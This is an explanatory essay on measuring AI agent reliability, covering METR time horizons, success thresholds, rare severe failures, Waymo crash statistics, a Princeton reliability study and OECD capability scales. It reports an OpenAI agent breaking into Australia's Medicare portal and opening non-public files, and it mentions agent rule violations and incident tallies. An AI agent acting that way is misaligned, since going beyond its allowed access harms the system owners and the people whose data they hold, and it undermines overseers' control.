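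People fail at long tasks too, so a proposal debated on the forum LessWrong would replace the fixed threshold with a comparison to METR's human testers. A model's horizon would be the longest task at which it is still more reliable than they are. On this measure horizons had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with seven months for the 50% horizon over the same period. But the human curve is an unreliable basis for comparison, because METR's testers had weak incentives and sometimes gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Extending their curve to month-long tasks would give them a success rate of about 3%. Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, but it would have been 36 minutes if better-motivated people had succeeded about twice as often on the longest tasks.

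### Half-lives and compounding errors

Why should success fall with length at all? In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success would then decay like a radioactive element:

chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the half-life, which is also the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is T × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32T, and the 99% horizon is about T/70. Every ratio is fixed, so a stricter threshold is again purely a delay. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would lag by about six months.

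Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a more pessimistic argument in talks in 2023. Language models write one token, or piece of a word, at a time. If each token has a chance e of introducing an error that the model can't recover from, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, the probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. LeCun concluded that this type of model could not be fixed.

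The two arguments are almost the same mathematically. Both assume that the risk stays constant and that a single error ruins the result. But Ord applied the idea to whole tasks and allowed the half-life to grow with each new model. Ord also noted that the human success rate fell more slowly than it would under a constant risk, perhaps because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

Error correction can greatly raise the success rate on long tasks. An agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps would finish a 500-step task 0.7% of the time if every error were fatal. If it repaired 95% of its errors, only 0.05% of its steps would be fatal and it would finish 78% of the time. The risk per step could still be constant, so Ord's formula might still hold with a much longer half-life, but LeCun's conclusion would not. Zhu and colleagues' trained agents benefited from such repairs, and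 Lean gives a model the chance to make them in a proof. Anthropic's 73,000-line proof would have been practically impossible if every wrong token had been fatal.

A single half-life fits the newer horizon data poorly. It would make the 50% horizon 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but in METR's fitted curves the ratio was 5.5 for GPT-5 and about ten for the two Claude models. The runs on individual tasks are stronger evidence. If GPT-5's half-life were the same on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on fewer than one in ten tasks near its horizon, but they did on about two thirds. Much of the decline in success with task length must therefore come from longer tasks being more likely to contain something the model can't do, which retrying or working more carefully won't fix.

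A task's length is sometimes a poor guide to its difficulty. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* pointed out that the model solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours and about half of those lasting four to sixteen hours. Each group contains few tasks, but no curve in which the success rate falls steadily with task length can reproduce that pattern.

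### Delegated work at OpenAI

METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic marking, which most jobs lack. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offered a rare check against real work, by estimating how often agents completed research tasks from its own staff without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

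| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

A METR-style curve through the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of about five months. Extending the same curves to 80% gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. The 80% figures are uncertain because they extrapolate from success rates between 13% and 46%. Still, the same four percentages can indicate rapid progress or almost none, depending on the required success rate.

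Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues for the second account. Naam used models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to forecast their METR-style horizons. At 80% success, the forecasts were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for matching models. The gap was also growing, because the internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the forecasts.

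One of the three objections Naam addresses in an addendum is that the index may be the wrong measure, and some evidence supports it. Naam's conversion gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 133 times OpenAI's implied internal horizon of about 12 minutes. But in its own tests in November, METR measured a 50% horizon of about 27 hours, so the conversion probably makes the best models' 80% horizon several times too long. Correcting for that wouldn't close the gap, because even a tenth of 27 hours is more than 13 times Naam's 12 minutes.

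Another objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. If 15% of them were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to score 80% overall, but on only 59% to score 50%. Impossible tasks could therefore keep the 80% horizon low long after the 50% horizon had risen. Critics also suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies, and OpenAI's and Google's data can't show whether it is.

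The trend could also understate progress, since researchers may hand over harder work as agents improve. But the low success rate is hard to dismiss, and other tests support it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In METR's November tests, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor, of the Princeton group, welcomed the move to more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short.

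Test results can also overstate the quality of code. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but tools have improved greatly since then. In a small pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6.

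### How much the threshold moves forecasts

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". *AI 2027* charted the 80% horizon. A commenter replying to tdo read its fastest curve as predicting a horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so someone who mistook the 50% figure for the 80% one would have thought the forecast was on track.

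Forecasts of more distant milestones depend less on the required success rate than on the assumed shape of growth. The Bayesian reanalysis in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates when horizons will reach 125 years, a level it associates with AI Futures' automated coder milestone. With exponential growth, the average date is July 2032 at 50% success. Requiring 80% success on a task of typical difficulty moves it to December 2032, and requiring 80% over all tasks of that length moves it to August 2034. Assuming accelerating growth at 50% success brings the date forward to December 2029, and the existing data fit both growth curves about equally well. METR notes that in AI Futures' model, changing a single parameter for how quickly growth accelerates can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

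## What average scores miss about rare and severe failures

Success rates count trivial and disastrous failures equally. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a critic of language models, has long argued that impressive results hide the failures that matter most.

### Marcus's argument and the reply to it

In *"Math is hard" — if you are an LLM*, Marcus (2023) pointed out that a 70% success rate is excellent for basketball free throws but terrible for multiplication, where a nearly right answer is useless.

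In 2026 Marcus applied the same reasoning to METR's chart of time horizons. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a 50% success rate gives no information about reliable performance, that nobody has data for 95% or 99% success rates, and that the chart covers only software. It also credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools such as code interpreters and verifiers, which work best in programming and mathematics. Marcus is right that the data are missing, but this doesn't show that reliability has stayed the same.

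In the essay, Marcus also predicted that Anthropic's Mythos model would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. That is a later model, so he may have been right about Mythos, but scores soon exceeded the range he predicted.

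Marcus has recently warned of failures worse than wrong answers. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus (2026) writes that companies have let agents loose on the internet without being able to control them, and that the models lack the common sense to refrain from harm. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that, in a television interview, Marcus warned of deaths and vulnerable infrastructure. Neither article gives a limit on how often a useful system may make such catastrophic errors.

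The mathematical results of autumn 2026 changed Marcus's tone more than his argument. After OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that nobody outside the company knew the failure rate. The system might be a step towards general intelligence or only a clever use of the proof checker Lean. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. The essay repeats Alpöge's claim that the proof was 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this was a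 joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

Humans guided Claude, so it is fair not to credit it alone with the Riemann proof. Human guidance is a weaker objection to AI mathematics in general, since OpenAI says most of its October results came from a single prompt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about AI, answers the suspicion that laboratories show off only the problems that suit AI by noting that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the result to watch for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that the same methods will work for anything "you can definitely test". Rare failures are hard to test for, so both Yudkowsky and Marcus could be right.

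The best reply to Marcus is that a system that occasionally makes a terrible mistake can still be more capable than its predecessor, and more useful when somebody checks its work. Suppose each success is worth $20 and each ordinary failure costs $10. An older agent that succeeds 80% of the time and has ordinary failures the rest of the time earns an average of $14 per task. A newer one succeeds 97.9% of the time and has ordinary failures 2% of the time, but once in a thousand tasks it makes an error that costs $10,000, so it averages only $9.38.

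If a reviewer catches nine in ten of the $10,000 errors before they do damage, the newer agent earns $18.38 per task, not counting the reviewer's pay. The older one could earn at most $16, even if the reviewer caught every failure. So Marcus would be right to keep the newer agent away from unsupervised work, but it is still an improvement over the older one.

Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* similarly distinguishes coding assistants, whose output a person reviews, from customer-service agents that act alone. But review has drawbacks. METR warns that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. A reviewer who sees a serious error only once in a thousand tasks may also stop looking carefully.

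### How many trials it takes to rule out a failure

In an ordinary benchmark of 300 tasks, there is a 74% chance that the $10,000 error in this example would never occur. If it did, the agent would still score close to its usual average, and the score would not show that one failure had cost a thousand times as much as the others.

A clean record sets only a loose limit on the failure rate. If an agent fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

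(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. If one trial fails, ruling out the 1% rate takes about 470 trials instead.

METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which matches this rule. Its enlarged suite had only 228 tasks in all. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks would also have to be faulty. If 2% were impossible, a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero.

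Trials also have to be independent and resemble the real work. An agent could pass all 26 of the airline tasks in τ-bench that have no known faults and still fail as many as 11% of other airline requests. Repeating the same 26 tasks would do little to lower that limit.

### Self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars have spent longer than any other AI developers trying to turn a good demonstration into a reliable product. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI at Tesla, calls this the "march of nines". In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that each further nine takes about the same amount of work. By that estimate, going from 90% to 99.999% would take four times as much work as reaching 90%. The testing required grows much faster, because each nine takes ten times as many trials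 to confirm as the one before.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argued in a 2023 essay for *IEEE Spectrum* that self-driving cars replace drivers' mistakes with programmers' mistakes, and that their software can fail in ways that are hard to predict. Cars in a fleet share software, so one fault can affect thousands of them at once. Safe miles driven before a software update may also be poor evidence of safety after it.

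The best evidence on whether driverless cars have come far enough comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in five US urban areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
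| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The benchmark is the rate of police-reported crashes among people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. It raises the human injury rate to account for injuries that drivers never report to police, but doesn't do this for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

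Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 predicted by the human benchmark. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap. The figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo's cars had no such crashes in Atlanta, but they had driven only 8.6 million miles there. By the 3/n rule, their true rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is above Atlanta's human benchmark of 0.22.

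Death rates are even harder to compare. Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and driving in the United States causes only a little more than one death per 100 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a death, that would only show that their death rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles. This is so close to the human rate that it could hardly prove the cars were less deadly than human drivers.

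This is Waymo's own analysis, and the company acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. The analysis also compares Waymo's cars with average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove in 2023. That isn't a strong objection to the results for these cities, because the precision of the results depends on the number of miles and crashes, not on the share of national traffic. It would be a good objection to applying them to freeways or snowy mountain roads.

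### The Princeton reliability study

AI agents have no equivalent of Waymo's mileage records, so researchers have to rely on benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks in τ-bench and GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. Each model attempted every task five times.

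The study divides reliability into four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Robustness is whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, tool failures and changes in data formats.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
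- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm this does.

The consistency score for outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves the task. The score is 1 for a task that the agent always solves or always fails, 0.36 for one it solves four times in five, and 0.04 for one it solves three times in five. Estimating p from only five runs makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt should score 0, but with five runs per task it would score 0.2 on average.

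Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall number, and leave safety out. Their reason is that an agent which behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look excellent in an average. They report a separate safety score instead:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a serious one 1. This score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent that commits a serious violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation on 4%. Anyone deciding whether to use an agent should look at the number of violations at each severity level, which the study also gives for the airline tasks.

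Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA they became no better at telling which of their answers were right. Most models handled tool failures well, but some still did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind.

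The study used two benchmarks, each with a single agent design, which is a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general. A language model judged the safety violations and may have misjudged some. The researchers also set randomness to zero where they could, which may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. The study included none of the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

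Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs a separate measure even for very capable models. They say capability ensures reliability only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

That answer works well for hard tasks, but accuracy starts to guarantee consistency well before it reaches 100%. An agent that averages 70% can have a consistency score as low as 0.16, whereas one that averages 95% can't score below 0.81, however its failures are distributed. The objection is therefore mostly right about consistency on tasks that agents have nearly mastered. It is still wrong about severity, because the 5% of attempts that fail could include anything from a typing error to a deleted database.

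### How steady progress can leave consistency unchanged

METR's finding of similar long-run growth at 50% and 80% success may be compatible with Princeton's finding of small gains, because they use different measures. METR measures how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate, while Princeton's consistency score measures whether the agent gets the same result each time on a fixed set of tasks.

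| | Always solves | Solves half the time | Never solves | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent | under 1 hour | 1 to 4 hours | over 4 hours | 37.5% | 0.75 |
| Newer agent | under 4 hours | 4 to 16 hours | over 16 hours | 62.5% | 0.75 |

The newer agent handles tasks four times as long at every success rate, and the number of tasks it always solves has doubled. Its consistency score is unchanged because it still solves ten tasks only about half the time. A business that can identify the tasks the agent always solves benefits greatly, while one that sends it every task will get as many unpredictable results as before. Princeton's overall score also includes robustness and predictability, which time horizons don't measure.

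### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files. The Australian government revealed the breach in September (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). He called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

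One confirmed case is enough to prove that an OpenAI agent could break into a government system under the conditions of that run, whatever the agent's average benchmark score. The case also gives OpenAI a reason to find and fix the cause without waiting for statistics.

The case doesn't show how often such breaches happen. One breach in a thousand comparable runs would make such agents unusable, while one in a hundred million would be a very different problem. Calculating the rate would require a count of comparable runs and some assurance that OpenAI had found every breach among them.

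Even a large count of incidents doesn't give a failure rate unless we also know the number of runs. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report on incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most of which are not known to have caused real-world harm. If there were 30,000 incidents in 3 million runs, the rate would be 1%. In 30 billion runs, it would be one in a million. Marcus still has a point, because the public bears the total harm, whatever the rate. A company that cuts its agents' incident rate to a tenth but runs them a hundred times as often will cause ten times as many incidents.

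### The OECD's scales and jagged abilities

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to include reliability in how it defines an ability. Its AI Capability Indicators, developed over five years with more than 50 experts and released in June 2025, rate AI on nine scales. Six cover mental and social abilities, such as language, creativity and problem solving, and three cover vision, handling objects and robotics. Each scale has five levels, from tasks that AI has largely solved at level 1 to human-level performance at level 5.

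The OECD describes each level by what systems can do "accurately and consistently", so a single impressive demonstration or an ability that comes and goes shouldn't earn a level. GPT-4o reached level 3 for language, and hallucinations were one of the reasons it went no higher, according to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*. But "consistently" could mean 95% of the time to one expert and 99.9% to another, a fiftyfold difference in failures.

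The ratings are also out of date. The OECD finalized them in November 2024, still describes the indicators as a beta version, and doesn't seem to have published new ratings since. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) instead matches the indicators to occupations, and finds that some jobs are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision.

Separate scales are useful because AI abilities are "jagged", meaning that a system can be superb at one task and poor at another that people find no harder. METR found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and mathematics. One of its researchers put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee. To use Marcus's example, a 16-hour software horizon doesn't guarantee that a system can watch a new two-hour film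 and discuss the plot sensibly.

Any single score averages over these differences. A system at level 5 for language and level 1 for manipulation has the same average as one at level 3 for both. The first might write a hospital's discharge letters and the second might help move its patients, but the hospital couldn't tell from the average which one it was buying.
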